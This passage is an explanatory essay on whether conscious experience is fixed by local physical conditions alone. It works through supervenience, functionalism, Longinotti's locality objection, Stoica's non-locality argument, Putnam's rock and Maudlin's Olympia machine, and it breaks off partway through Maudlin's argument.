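# Whether an experience is determined by local physical conditions alone

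## What local conditions are, and why theories of experience disagree about them

Philosophers of mind disagree about how much of the physical world an experience depends on. An experience, also called phenomenal consciousness, is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as being in pain or seeing red. On some theories, activity in one part of a brain over a fraction of a second is enough for an experience. On others, the experience also depends on parts of the brain that are idle at the time, what the person would have done in other circumstances, or the history that produced the person's nervous system. Critics think an experience cannot depend on facts so remote from it. They mainly criticize functionalism and computationalism, which explain an experience by what a state does rather than what it is made of.

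Suppose that a man called Henry has a toothache at 12:05. He has an infected tooth, signals are running along a nerve from his jaw, and several regions of his brain are active. He would also take an aspirin if offered one, he has had toothaches before, his nervous system is a product of evolution, and the Moon is a certain distance away. Theories of pain disagree about which of these facts must hold for the toothache to occur. Nobody thinks the Moon matters, but each of the other facts matters according to some theory.

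The local conditions of the toothache are the physical properties of a stated region over a stated short time, described without reference to anything outside them. The region might be a patch of Henry's cortex, his whole brain or his whole body, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Duplicates and supervenience

The usual test of whether a property is local, or intrinsic, is whether a thing shares it with every exact duplicate of itself, whatever the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), which takes this test from the philosopher David Lewis, gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as an example of one that is not. A copy of Henry on the Moon would have his mass but not his weight. The test's results are not always clear. Some philosophers doubt that even shape is intrinsic, because an object's shape may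 depend on the curvature of the space around it. Theories of experience disagree, roughly, about whether having a toothache is more like having a certain mass or a certain weight.

Philosophers use the word supervenience to state the same idea for whole families of properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* summarizes it as "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, says more exactly that one family of properties supervenes on a second if any two things alike in the second are necessarily alike in the first. So toothaches supervene on brain states if no two people with physically identical brains could differ in whether they have a toothache. The relation can hold in one direction only, so toothaches could supervene on brain states even if two people with quite different brains both had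 toothaches.

"Necessarily" may mean here that the laws of nature rule out a difference or, more strongly, that no possible universe contains one. Most of the dispute about functionalism requires only the weaker meaning.

### Fixing and reading off

If toothaches supervene on brain states, then the state of Henry's brain fixes whether he has one. It does not follow that anyone could work out from that state whether he has one. The two claims are easy to confuse because "determined" can mean either "fixed" or "found out". People say both that brain activity determined that Henry was in pain and that a doctor with a scanner determined it.

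One thing can determine another even when nobody can work out the second from the first. For example, a number determines its prime factors. The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, and anyone with a pencil can find them in a few minutes. A 600-digit product of two large primes also determines its factors, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a lifetime. Encrypted computations raise the same difficulty about machines, because they look like noise to an observer without the key.

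People can also reliably infer a fact from local conditions that don't determine it. A collector who sees the date 1921 on a coin can infer its age and will nearly always be right. But the coin's present condition does not determine its age, because a forger could in principle make an atom-for-atom copy today. The collector relies on background knowledge about where coins usually come from. For the same reason, a scanner that detected toothaches perfectly in hospital patients would not prove that brain activity alone determines a toothache. Failure to build such a scanner would not prove the opposite.

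### How a causal role reaches beyond the activity

Functionalism is the view that a state is a toothache because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude version for pain in general. Bodily injury tends to cause the state, which tends to make the person anxious, convince them that something is wrong with their body, and make them want the state to end. It also causes wincing or moaning if no stronger desire gets in the way. Someone is in pain at a given time if and only if some state of theirs is playing this role at that time. Certain nerve cells play the role in Henry, but something else might play it in a creature built of silicon. Francescotti, in *The Non-Reductionist's Troubles with Supervenience*, draws a consequence that bears on locality. If functionalism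 is right, an event in the brain realizes a mental property (is the physical occurrence that plays the role) because of its role, not its intrinsic physical features.

Such a role consists largely of dispositions, which are what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The logical behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century took "Henry has a toothache" to mean only that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. This account faced counterexamples, such as people who hide severe pain and actors who feign it. Functionalists revised it to include the person's other mental states. If Henry is in a job interview at 12:05 and sits still, a functionalist can still say that he has a toothache, because he would have moaned if not for his stronger wish to get the job. But the revised account still relies on dispositions, so its description of what Henry feels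 at 12:05 refers to moaning that never happens.

Computationalism is the form of functionalism in which the relevant role is that of a state in a computation. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes a machine that sells Coke for a dime and has two states, S1 and S2. In S1, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. Being in S1 or S2 consists only in what the machine would do if given each coin, including a coin it never receives, so its parts can be of almost any kind.

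Now suppose a customer puts a nickel into a Coke machine in S1 at 12:05. The conditional about dimes plays no part in what happens next. Yet if the dime mechanism had jammed that morning, the machine would not have been in S1, even though the nickel would have gone through it in exactly the same way. A computationalist about toothaches likewise claims that having a toothache depends on a table of conditionals, but a vastly larger one, nearly all of which are unused at any moment.

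Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, uses two terms from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker that help locate Henry's toothache in his brain. The core realizer of the toothache is the state or activity that occupies the pain role at 12:05. (In a real brain it would be spread out; the correlates of pain include the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.) The total realizer is that activity together with everything else it needs to have the role. Suppose Henry's pain is about to make him plan a trip to the medicine cabinet, but no signal has yet reached the regions that do the planning. Those regions are quiet, but their readiness to respond is still part of the total realizer. Functionalists have a reason to insist on this, because if the activity could have its role without the rest of the system, so could the temperature of a coffee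 cup, which would also set off planning if someone wired it to the right components.

Functionalists also disagree about what the toothache itself is. Role functionalists identify it with the higher-level property of being in some state that plays the role. Realizer functionalists identify it with the lower-level state that plays the role, which in Henry is the neural activity. On the realizer version, the toothache can be located in a small region of tissue, and only whether it is called a "toothache" depends on connections elsewhere. This version also makes it easier to explain how the toothache makes Henry's hand go to his jaw, since neural activity plainly moves hands and it is less clear what a higher-level property adds. The drawback is that Henry and a silicon creature whose inner states play exactly the same role may not, strictly, share a mental state. Most people who became functionalists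 to avoid that result prefer the role version.

### Kinds of non-local fact

An experience might depend on at least five kinds of fact beyond the activity that goes with it.

| Kind of fact | Example for Henry's toothache |
|---|---|
| Events or conditions elsewhere at the same time | Whether the quiet planning regions of his brain are intact at 12:05 |
| Past events | Whether evolution shaped his nerves to register damage to teeth |
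| What would have happened | Whether he would have taken an aspirin if someone had offered one |
| The surrounding matter | Whether a given mass of tissue is a whole brain or a part of a slightly bigger one |
| The laws of the whole universe | Whether the same brain state would hurt under different laws of nature |

The row on surrounding matter is the least familiar. Theodore Sider pointed out that most everyday properties are "maximal", meaning roughly that a large part of a thing with the property does not count as having it. A house minus one brick would be a house if it stood alone, but it is not a second house inside the complete one. Similarly, Henry's brain minus one neuron would presumably ache if it stood alone, yet few people would say that Henry's skull contains a second sufferer.

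Dualism is the clearest case for the last row. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) describes a form of dualism in which experiences and physical states are equally fundamental and laws of nature connect them. In a universe without those laws, a perfect copy of Henry's brain might have no experiences.

The rows overlap. In the third, what Henry would have done if offered an aspirin is a fact about an event that never took place, but the wiring of his brain at 12:05 may settle it, given the laws of nature and the manner of the offer. If so, exact duplicates of Henry must have the same dispositions, and the present state of his brain could fix an experience even if that experience depended on what would have happened. This is the natural first reply for a functionalist. It works only if the region includes the wiring, even the idle parts, and critics do not see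 why idle wiring should affect how anything feels.

### How large a region, and how long a time

"Local" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies a region and a time interval. The functionalist's toothache is not local if the region is only the active tissue, but it may well be if the region is the whole brain, depending on where the toothache's functional role begins and ends. Block notes that functionalists who rely on common sense describe inputs and outputs in terms of nearby objects and body movements, while those who rely on scientific psychology can describe them as signals in sensory and motor neurons. On the first description, the role extends past Henry's skin and includes the infected tooth and the hand on the jaw, but on the second it can stop at the edge of his nervous system.

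The length of time considered also matters. Activity in one region cannot affect another several centimetres away within a microsecond, but it easily can within a second.

Widening the region or the interval can always rescue a claim of supervenience. Kim takes this to its limit, where the base is the whole world and the claim is only that two worlds alike in every physical detail are alike in every mental one. Any physicalist can accept that, but it doesn't help with Henry. The useful question is how small the region can be. Saad makes this precise by defining the base of an experience as a physical state that is enough, given the laws of nature, for the experience to occur, and that has no smaller part which would also be enough. Theories of experience disagree about how far the base extends.

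According to the brain-state identity theory, the physical conditions that determine an experience do not extend far, because each type of experience is identical with a type of neural state. In the traditional example, pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, so pain occurs wherever that state occurs. Cutting the state's links to the rest of the brain makes no difference unless the cut changes the state itself.

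Functionalists need a larger physical base for an experience, usually something like the whole brain with its connections in working order. Longinotti objects that dependence on a base this large breaks the locality principle of physics.

Phenomenal externalists go further and hold that two physically identical brains could have different experiences because their surroundings or histories differ. Saad distinguishes several versions. Tracking theorists hold that the base of a perceptual experience includes a relation in which the brain state covaries with some quality in the environment. Naive realists hold that in accurate perception, perceiving the quality is itself part of the base, and embodiment theorists add features of the body. If a tracking theory held for pain as well, Henry's toothache would depend on a relation between his brain and damage to his tooth, and the same activity in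 a brain in a jar might not be a toothache. Some tracking theorists define the relation by what evolution selected the state to covary with. This makes experience depend on the distant past, which raises a problem about Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a man that forms by chance and has no past.

### Where the restriction to the current and internal came from

Work on belief produced the standard statement of the idea that psychology should confine itself to an organism's present, internal, physical condition. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, called this the principle of psychological autonomy. It holds that the properties a psychological theory uses to explain behaviour must supervene on the organism's "current, internal physical properties and relations", so a person and an atom-for-atom replica would share them all. The word "current" excludes the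 organism's past and future, and "internal" excludes its relations to its environment.

Many ordinary psychological descriptions fail this test. A man may remember watching the Watergate hearings on television, while a replica built long afterwards only seems to remember watching them. Stich replied that this difference doesn't help explain behavior, since both will talk and act alike, and the explanation lies in the seeming to remember, which they share. He also argued that many beliefs fail the test. If Stich believes he has tasted a certain 1962 wine, his belief may be true, but his new replica's matching belief is false, and Stich took beliefs that differ in truth to be different beliefs. Block similarly restricted functionalism to "narrow" mental states, whose conditions lie in some sense within the person.

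Kim brought the question closer to experience. He defined an internal property as one that a thing can have without existing at any other time and without any separate contingent thing existing. Being divorced is not internal, and neither is seeing a tree. A toothache looks internal, since the idea of Henry having a toothache at 12:05 doesn't seem to imply that he existed at 12:04. But an externalist who thinks that pain necessarily involves something outside the sufferer would deny this, so the definition alone cannot settle whether pain is internal.

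Kim then argued that internal psychological states do supervene on the organism's internal physical state at the time. A replica has the same physical structure and so the same dispositions to respond to stimuli. Psychologists explain a person's pattern of responses by positing inner states between stimulus and behaviour. If they posit certain states to explain Henry's responses, they must posit the same ones in his replica to be consistent, because its responses follow the same pattern. Kim expected readers to resist the functionalist step, which identifies psychological states with the states posited in this way. Somewhat oddly, this leading argument for locality at the scale of the whole organism rests on functionalism, which critics later said violates locality inside the brain.

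Kim hesitated to take that step for every mental state. He allowed that the argument did not cover "raw feels", presumably including toothaches, and he found it hard to see what a general argument about them would look like. Instead he offered the broad case for physicalism and the slowly accumulating observations that connect experiences with brain processes. Those observations are good evidence that the brain matters to a toothache, but much weaker evidence about whether surroundings, history or idle tissue matter too, because in ordinary patients the active tissue nearly always has a working brain around it and a normal past.

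## The objection from the locality principle of physics

Observations of ordinary patients leave the dispute open, so some critics of functionalism have turned to physics. Longinotti (2009) argued in *Computationalism and the Locality Principle* that computationalists must either violate a basic principle of physics or concede that computation does not determine experience.

According to the locality principle, as Longinotti (2018) states it in *Agency, Qualia and Life*, an event at a given place and time depends only on what is at that place and time. A billiard ball may be moving because of a long series of collisions among other balls, but how it moves depends only on how the last of them struck it. Likewise, gravity accelerates a mass in proportion to the strength of the gravitational field where the mass is. Causes can still form chains across space and time, as long as every link is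 local.

The 2009 argument has these steps:

1. According to computationalists, a core computational state realizes pain because of its position in a particular causal network of such states.
2. So what the core state realizes depends on events remote from it in space and time.
3. This dependence conflicts with the locality principle.
4. A computationalist could respect locality by holding that the type of the core state determines the experience, whatever the network around it.
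5. But a computational state considered by itself has no determinate type. It has no particular symbolic content, because it could be part of infinitely many algorithms.
6. So if locality holds, the computational nature of the state determines neither which experience it realizes nor whether it realizes any.
7. A computationalist who denies locality instead is no longer a physicalist, because this means accepting things that science rejected long ago, such as action at a distance and teleological causation (causation by a future goal).

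Longinotti concludes that formal computational operations are not enough for an experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness. One of its categories covers views like Longinotti's, which reject computational functionalism outright instead of limiting which computations would be enough.

The charge of teleology is the easiest to answer. Functionalists define pain partly by what it tends to cause, and Henry's brain activity already has that tendency at 12:05, even if he never reaches the medicine cabinet. The charge presumably arises because the definition can seem to imply that his trip to the cabinet at 12:06 helps make the earlier brain activity a pain.

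The first three steps challenge anyone who classifies mental states by their causal roles, while steps 4 to 6 challenge only those who think these roles are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion in the literature to conflating the two groups.

### Four bits in two programs

A small example, not Longinotti's own, illustrates step 5. Suppose two computers each have a register, a small store inside the processor, that holds the four bits 0110. The first computer is running a chess program that uses the bits to record which castling moves are still available, in the order White kingside, White queenside, Black kingside, Black queenside, so 0110 means that White may castle only on the queenside and Black only on the kingside. The second is running a payroll program, in which 0110 is the binary numeral for six and records six hours of overtime.

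The voltages in the two registers are the same. A moment later, the chess program checks one of the bits before considering a castling move, while the payroll program multiplies six by an hourly rate. The register's contents alone don't determine which of these will happen. Even the description "0110" depends on the surrounding circuits, since the same voltages would represent 1001, or nine, in a machine that treated a low voltage as 1.

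A computationalist might suppose that one vast program realizes a toothache at a step where the register holds 0110, that another realizes the smell of coffee at a step with the same bits, and that payroll programs with those bits realize no experience. The state of the register would then determine neither which experience occurs nor whether one occurs. The registers are exact duplicates and the experiences differ, so the problem is not only that an observer couldn't read the experience off the register.

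Longinotti uses this result to support two arguments associated with Block, about absent and inverted qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the way a toothache hurts. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a human-like body with a group of little men inside its hollow head. Lights in the head show incoming nerve signals, buttons send outgoing ones, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state of the system. Each man has one simple job. For example, when the card reads "G" and a certain light comes on, one of them presses a certain button and changes the card to "M". Together the men carry out the same table of conditionals as a real person. In a later version, a billion people in China do the work for an hour by two-way radio.

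According to a functionalist who identifies pain with a state in such a table, this system would be in pain whenever the person would. Block doubted that there would be anything it is like to be the system. If there isn't, pain is not a state in the table. The inverted qualia argument is similar, except that the person and the functional duplicate both have experiences, but different ones. When the duplicate looks at a ripe tomato, it has the experience that the person has when looking at grass.

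Block conceded that intuitions about such cases are fallible and need to be supported by principled argument. Longinotti offers the locality principle as support. If only local conditions determine an experience, and the local computational state is compatible with pain, some other experience or none, then we should expect absent and inverted qualia to be possible.

But Block's billion people duplicate a person's entire functional organization, whereas the chess and payroll computers share four bits and differ in almost everything else. The four bits could belong to a payroll program, but that is no reason to think that a system with Henry's whole organization could lack his toothache. Longinotti can connect the two arguments only by holding that the rest of the organization is too remote to matter, so his support for Block is no stronger than his use of the locality principle.

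### Influence and description

Physicists usually call a theory local if nothing done in one place can affect what happens in another until a signal or disturbance has had time to travel between them. Longinotti quotes a letter to Max Born in which Einstein warned that there could be no nearly closed systems and no testable laws without the axiom that an external influence on one object has no immediate effect on another object far away. This axiom restricts influences between objects. It does not settle whether every truth about an object concerns only the object's own location, and many such truths also concern things elsewhere.

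Suppose a woman in Lisbon is hanging out washing when her husband dies on a ship 6,000 kilometres away. She becomes a widow at that moment, a fiftieth of a second before light from the ship could reach her, but this does not threaten relativity. His death does not affect her pulse or thoughts until the phone rings. The philosopher Peter Geach called this a mere "Cambridge" change, in which a new description becomes true of something that has not itself altered.

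The billiard ball has relational properties too. If a shot sinks the ball and wins the game, the ball's motion depends only on the last collision, but whether the shot wins the game depends on every shot before it.

Step 2 does not by itself conflict with locality in the physicist's sense. Functionalists hold that whether the activity in Henry's brain is a toothache depends partly on the condition of planning regions several centimetres away. If a surgeon disabled those regions at 12:05, the activity would continue as before until some effect of the surgery reached it. Functionalists would still agree with everyone else about every voltage and chemical concentration in the active tissue. They would just stop calling the activity a toothache. Longinotti evidently knew of this problem, since he cites Geach and a paper by Francescotti on mere Cambridge properties.

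### Effects here and now

The obvious reply is that Henry's toothache, unlike the woman's widowhood, has effects here and now. Her husband's death does not affect her until the news arrives and makes her cry. Longinotti argues in his 2018 chapter that feelings have effects, because otherwise people would be oblivious to them. He adds that people who are insensitive to pain often die before adulthood because they fail to notice injuries. He compares the way a feeling guides behaviour to the way starlight guides a ship with automatic steering. The light exerts no relevant force on the ship, but a detector registers it and the ship's own machinery moves the rudder.

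This seems to bring back the conflict with physics. If the toothache makes a difference to Henry at 12:05, and the surgeon's cut at 12:05 ends the toothache, then the cut apparently makes an immediate difference several centimetres away.

A functionalist can answer by going through the effects one at a time. Henry's hand goes to his jaw because activity in his brain sends signals to his muscles. It still does when the planning regions are disabled, because the same activity sends the same signals. He no longer goes to the medicine cabinet, because signals from the active tissue arrive some milliseconds later at regions that cannot respond. No measurable effect of the activity changes before a signal has had time to travel from the active tissue to the disabled regions.

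This answer keeps functionalism consistent with physics, but it has drawbacks. If realizer functionalists are right that the toothache is the neural activity, Henry presumably feels the same after the cut as before, and their view is close to the brain-state identity theory. Role functionalists have to say that the toothache contributes to his hand movement in some weaker way than the neural activity does, perhaps as a glass's fragility matters to its breaking even though its molecular bonds cause it to break.

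The objection depends on whether the painfulness of a toothache is itself something that happens in the active tissue, in addition to the voltages and the chemistry. If it is, a distant cut that instantly removed it would violate locality. If painfulness consists in relations between the active tissue and other things, removing it from a distance is no more mysterious than a man's death making his distant wife a widow. No law of physics settles this question, so Longinotti's argument works only for people who already think that a pain is a local occurrence. Many people do think so, and Maudlin's machine and Antony's case of Sam, both published before Longinotti's paper, challenge functionalists without relying on the locality principle.

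### Drawing the region around the whole system

Longinotti makes computationalists choose between a core state that is too small to determine anything and a network that is too remote. Many would reject both options and say that the experience belongs to the whole system. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993), defines implementation in a way that suits this reply. A physical system implements a computation when its physical states can be grouped so that each group corresponds to one formal state, and the causal transitions between groups correspond to the formal transitions.

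By this definition, the four bits in the register implement neither chess nor payroll. The whole computer implements one or the other, and the two computers are not physical duplicates, because one has a chess program in its memory and the other a payroll program. If the local conditions are those of the whole machine, they determine which program is running. Step 5 remains true of the register, but computationalists do not claim that a register can have an experience such as a toothache. Chalmers thinks that computations specify patterns of causal organization and that having a mind depends on those patterns, and he makes no use of symbolic content here.

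In his 2018 chapter, Longinotti in effect replies by imagining two computers in exactly the same physical state. The first reached that state by running the algorithm that supposedly produces a feeling, while someone put the second directly into it. If the first has the feeling and the second does not, he argues, the cause of the difference cannot be physical, since any memory of the computation in the first computer is also in the second. He adds that a Turing machine's next state depends only on its current state and input, so an effect that depended on a pattern of earlier states would not be the result of a computation.

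The objection is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that a feeling requires a certain sequence of past steps, though an externalist would object that a difference in history is a physical difference. Block's machine functionalist can accept that either both computers have the feeling or neither does. *Troubles with Functionalism* says that a system can satisfy a table of conditionals "even if it exists for only an instant", and the same conditionals are true of both computers.

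Longinotti also appeals to Kim's later formulation of minimal physicalism, that anything with a mental property at a time has, at that same time, a physical property that guarantees it. This rules out dependence on the past but not on the quiet parts of Henry's brain, because the thing that has the toothache may be Henry as a whole, and the physical property that guarantees the toothache may be a property of his whole brain.

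Someone still has to specify where the system ends. Block addressed this question when he considered how a flood of the Yangtze might disrupt the people simulating a brain. He replied that whoever describes a system decides which signals count as its inputs and outputs, and that functionalists need only one boundary that gives the system the right organization. In his example, the boundary encloses a region so large that light takes more than a hundredth of a second to cross it. A critic may well ask how a single experience could occur in such a region.

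### Whether the objection proves too much

In *Are mental states nonlocal?* (2021), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica asks this question about brains as well as computers. Stoica imagines a computer whose parts are on space stations orbiting different stars, with only two bits on each station. The stations exchange radio signals, and each step takes thousands or millions of years. If computers can have experiences, this one should be able to. Any such experience would depend on bits that are "spacelike separated", meaning that not even light could travel from one to the other in time to affect it. Stoica also asks what would make the right bits belong to one experience if nearby stations held bits from a different computer.

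His proof starts from the assumption that mental states are a function of physical states, which he writes as

mental state = Ψ(physical state).

The physical state underlying an experience extends through space. A system has direct access only to its present state, and in a local theory each event has direct access only to the physical quantities at its own location. So at any instant the parts of a brain are isolated from one another. Yet experiences are unified. If Henry's tooth aches while an interviewer asks him a question, he feels the ache and hears the question together. Stoica concludes that an experience depends instantaneously on events that cannot affect each other at that instant, and that classical physics cannot account for this. He takes this to refute the claim that classical computation is enough for experience.

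If Stoica is right, however, computationalists are no worse off than many of their opponents. The thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex are centimetres apart, and two simultaneous events are spacelike separated no matter how close they are. An identity theorist who says that Henry's toothache is activity in those regions has the same problem as someone who says that it is a computation.

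Longinotti hopes to avoid the problem by locating feelings in specialized neurons, where he thinks living matter converts the energy of nerve impulses into a new form of energy that no one has yet measured. But his evidence concerns whole populations of neurons. In experiments where rats work for electrical stimulation of the brain, the strength of the reward depends on the total firing rate in the relevant neurons. He suggests that the intensity of the pleasure is proportional to the total energy of the converted impulses. A total over many neurons is not located at any one of them, so by his own definition the intensity of a pleasure seems not to be local.

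Stoica considers how small the physical basis of an experience could be. Researchers have stored a bit in a single holmium atom, and one might suppose that a brain or computer processes one bit at a time, with each bit supporting the experience of that moment. But one bit would allow only two possible experiences at any moment, which is far too few, and even a single atom occupies more than a point in space.

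One could instead question whether dependence on separated events is a problem. The total electric charge of a brain depends on every charged particle in it, and its temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of molecules throughout it. Neither violates locality. Stoica agrees, but says that physicists can explain everything a hot object does by local interactions, without mentioning the temperature of the whole. Heat damages skin locally, and mercury rises in a thermometer because of local collisions. He thinks an experience is different because we are directly aware of it as a unified whole.

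This reply depends on the premise that experiences are unified in a way that relations among separate parts cannot explain. Stoica admits that readers can reject this premise, and functionalists have reason to. They can say that the ache and the question belong to one experience because they jointly affect what Henry says, remembers and does next. These effects take a fraction of a second, which is ample time for signals to pass between the regions involved. Stoica objects that an experience spread over time would depend on separate moments instead of separate places, but a functionalist who accepts dependence on separate places will probably accept this too.

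Longinotti faces a problem whether he reads the locality principle strictly or loosely. If an experience may depend only on what is at a single point, the principle rules out nearly every physical theory of experience, apparently including his own. But if an experience may depend on a few cubic centimetres of active tissue, the principle gives no reason to exclude the quiet tissue beside it.

Relativity does complicate the idea of a state that extends through space. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they would disagree about the present state of Stoica's galactic computer. If two stations were 100,000 light years apart, an observer moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to them could disagree with them by about ten years. Stoica suggests that all observers might give essentially the same account if mental changes were slow enough, but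 he says he has no answer to the problem. The effect is negligible for a brain. Across ten centimetres, the same speed produces a disagreement of about 30 million-billionths of a second, whereas a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second.

### Quantum non-locality

Entanglement is the best-known challenge to locality in physics. Two particles that have interacted can later give correlated results when physicists measure them far apart, and the correlations are stronger than ordinary theories of local causes allow. Longinotti accepts that all the possible explanations seem to involve some non-local influence. This may be why, in 2009, he asked readers to accept the locality principle only for "macro events".

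Entanglement does undermine one idea that makes his objection attractive, namely that the physical condition of a region always consists of the conditions at its individual points. The joint state of two entangled particles includes more than their separate states, so some physical states belong to a whole and not to its parts. Anyone who thinks an experience belongs to a whole brain can cite this as a precedent.

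But entanglement gives functionalists no mechanism. No one can use entangled particles to send messages, because measuring one particle does not change the statistics of results for the other. Longinotti adds that local events at a neuron's synapses fully explain whether the neuron fires. Ordinary wiring is enough to make the planning regions of Henry's brain ready to respond, so functionalists need not suppose that these regions are entangled with the tissue active at 12:05.

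Stoica has more hope for quantum explanations. Since quantum theory is the only established source of non-locality, he thinks it is reasonable to look there for an explanation of the unity of experience. He offers only a loose analogy between an experience, which depends on many parts of the brain at once, and a quantum state, which depends on the positions of many particles at once. He calls his ideas about how the two might be connected "wild speculations".

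Entangled states would also have to last long enough in warm, wet tissue to make a difference. Stoica reports that critics expect them to vanish almost immediately, while defenders have argued for 10 to 100 microseconds and perhaps a thousand times longer. He proposes an experiment, far beyond present technology, in which scientists would eliminate all entanglement in someone's brain without disturbing its classical workings and see whether the person's experience changed. The result could be hard to interpret because, if classical processes control speech, the person would give the same reports whether or not the experience had changed.

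## Whether a computation's unused machinery can matter to experience

For a functionalist, the quiet planning regions of Henry's brain help make his brain activity a toothache because of what they would do if signals reached them. Computationalists have a further reason to consider what a system would do in other circumstances, because if that didn't matter, almost any object would be running almost any program.

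### The rock that runs every program

In the 1980s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that anyone can match an ordinary object to any program by choosing the right labels. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* retells the argument with a rock falling into a well. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B when it runs. The rock's physical condition changes as it falls, so one can divide the fall into four stages and label them A, B, A and B. The rock has then gone through the program's states in the right order. John Searle similarly thought that somewhere in a wall, molecules must be moving in a pattern that matches a word-processing program. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the changing shape of a falling leaf's shadow could be matched to a program in the same way.

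Suppose that running a certain program is enough for a toothache, and that an object runs a program whenever its physical states can be labelled as the program's states. Then a falling rock has a toothache, along with every other experience that a program could produce. Most computationalists take this as a reason to require more than labels for running a program.

What the rock lacks is alternatives. A computer that goes from A to B on reading a 1 would have gone somewhere else on reading a 0, but a falling rock doesn't read anything, and the labels leave open what it would have done in other circumstances. This is how Chalmers excludes it, since his definition of implementation also covers the transitions that a given run never makes. He also treats the overall state of a program as a combination of the states of many parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical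 system. This makes a match by relabelling much harder to find. Egan (2012), who discusses his definition, thinks one must also consider what an organism uses a computation for. (An encrypted program may look as random as the molecules in a wall, but it does satisfy the conditionals.)

The conditionals rule out rocks, but they also make the computation depend on parts that may stay idle for the whole run, such as those that would have handled a 0. The dime mechanism in Block's Coke machine is another example.

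### Maudlin's three claims

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) uses these idle parts to argue that no computational theory of experience can be right, because three claims conflict. The first two are part of the theory, and he states them in terms of Turing machines, idealized computers that read and change symbols on a tape one at a time.

1. The sufficiency condition: for every type of experience there is a program, a state of the tape and a sequence of machine states such that any machine with that program, going through that sequence on that tape, has the experience while it does so.
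2. The necessity condition: a physical system can have an experience only if it is describable as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation.
3. The supervenience thesis: two physical systems "engaged in precisely the same physical activity" through a period have the same experiences, if any, through that period.

The word "nontrivial" excludes machines that ignore their input and do the same thing every time.

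According to the supervenience thesis, the activity in Henry's brain is enough to fix his experiences. This is a stronger claim than that the physical state of his whole brain fixes them. A motionless object beside his active neurons is part of the physical state of the region, but adding or removing it doesn't change the activity. According to the thesis, then, adding or removing the object can't affect his toothache.

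Maudlin cites evidence that stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences, and that types of mental activity correlate with types of electrical activity on an electroencephalograph. Like the observations Kim relied on, this evidence comes from brains whose idle parts were presumably in working order. Maudlin also argues more directly that a pain exists entirely in the event of someone feeling it. If Henry's toothache is complete at 12:05, only what is happening at 12:05 should be relevant to producing it, and an object that has no causal contact with any of that should be irrelevant.

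Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a given program. He gives no weight to the intuition that a strange material couldn't have experiences. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do.

### Building Olympia

The construction works for any program, but it is easier to follow with a tiny one. The example used here is not Maudlin's own, and nobody would think its program sufficient for experience.

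Maudlin begins with an ordinary machine, Klara, which he imagines as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. A moving head drops a float into a trough to find out which, and can then fill or drain it. Suppose that Klara moves along the row one trough at a time and drains every third full trough. Three states are enough for this:

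| State | If the trough is empty | If the trough is full |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in A | Go to B |
| B | Stay in B | Go to C |
| C | Stay in C | Drain the trough and go to A |

Klara starts in state A with four troughs, which are full, empty, full and full. The run goes like this:

| Trough | Contents | State on arrival | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | A | None |
| 2 | Empty | B | None |
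| 3 | Full | B | None |
| 4 | Full | C | Drain |

Afterwards Klara is in state A again, ready for a fifth trough.

In a more interesting program, the head would move back and forth. Maudlin therefore rearranges the troughs in the order the run visits them and gives Klara a map of the changes. If the run returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe so that they always have the same contents. The head now moves only to the right.

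Next he builds a much simpler device, an arm that travels along the row and does to each trough what Klara did on this one run. In the small example, the arm passes over three troughs and knocks open the drain of the fourth. For runs in which Klara fills troughs, the arm also carries a hose.

The arm changes the troughs as Klara did, but it isn't running Klara's program. If the first trough had been empty, Klara would have reached the fourth in state B and left it full. The arm would have drained the fourth trough anyway, because the water doesn't affect what the arm does. Maudlin says that a computationalist must deny that the arm alone has any experience, since at best it computes a constant function.

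He then adds the missing conditionals. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the water level from the recorded run and releases as the arm arrives. Each trough also gets a complete copy of Klara, with a block of wood jamming its gears. The copy is frozen in the state in which Klara arrived at that trough, so the copies at the example's four troughs are in states A, B, B and C. If a trough's contents differ from the recording, its float rises or falls and pulls a chain that removes the block from the copy beside it. That copy starts up from the correct state, and a second chain stops the arm. One further copy, frozen in state A, takes over if the arm reaches the end. A run with steps numbered 0 to *N* therefore uses *N* + 2 copies, or five in the example.

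The whole assembly is Olympia, which Maudlin defines as being in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing over a trough at which Klara was in that state. The conditionals are now true of Olympia. If the first trough is empty, its float drops, the first copy starts in state A, and everything proceeds as it would have with Klara. The same is true of all 16 ways of filling four troughs. According to Maudlin, having a program is just having these dispositions.

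### Why the three claims conflict

Suppose Klara's program is enough for a toothache, and someone runs Olympia on the original troughs. The arm moves along, the latches open, and every float stays in place. The chains hang slack, and no gear turns in any copy of Klara until the arm has finished.

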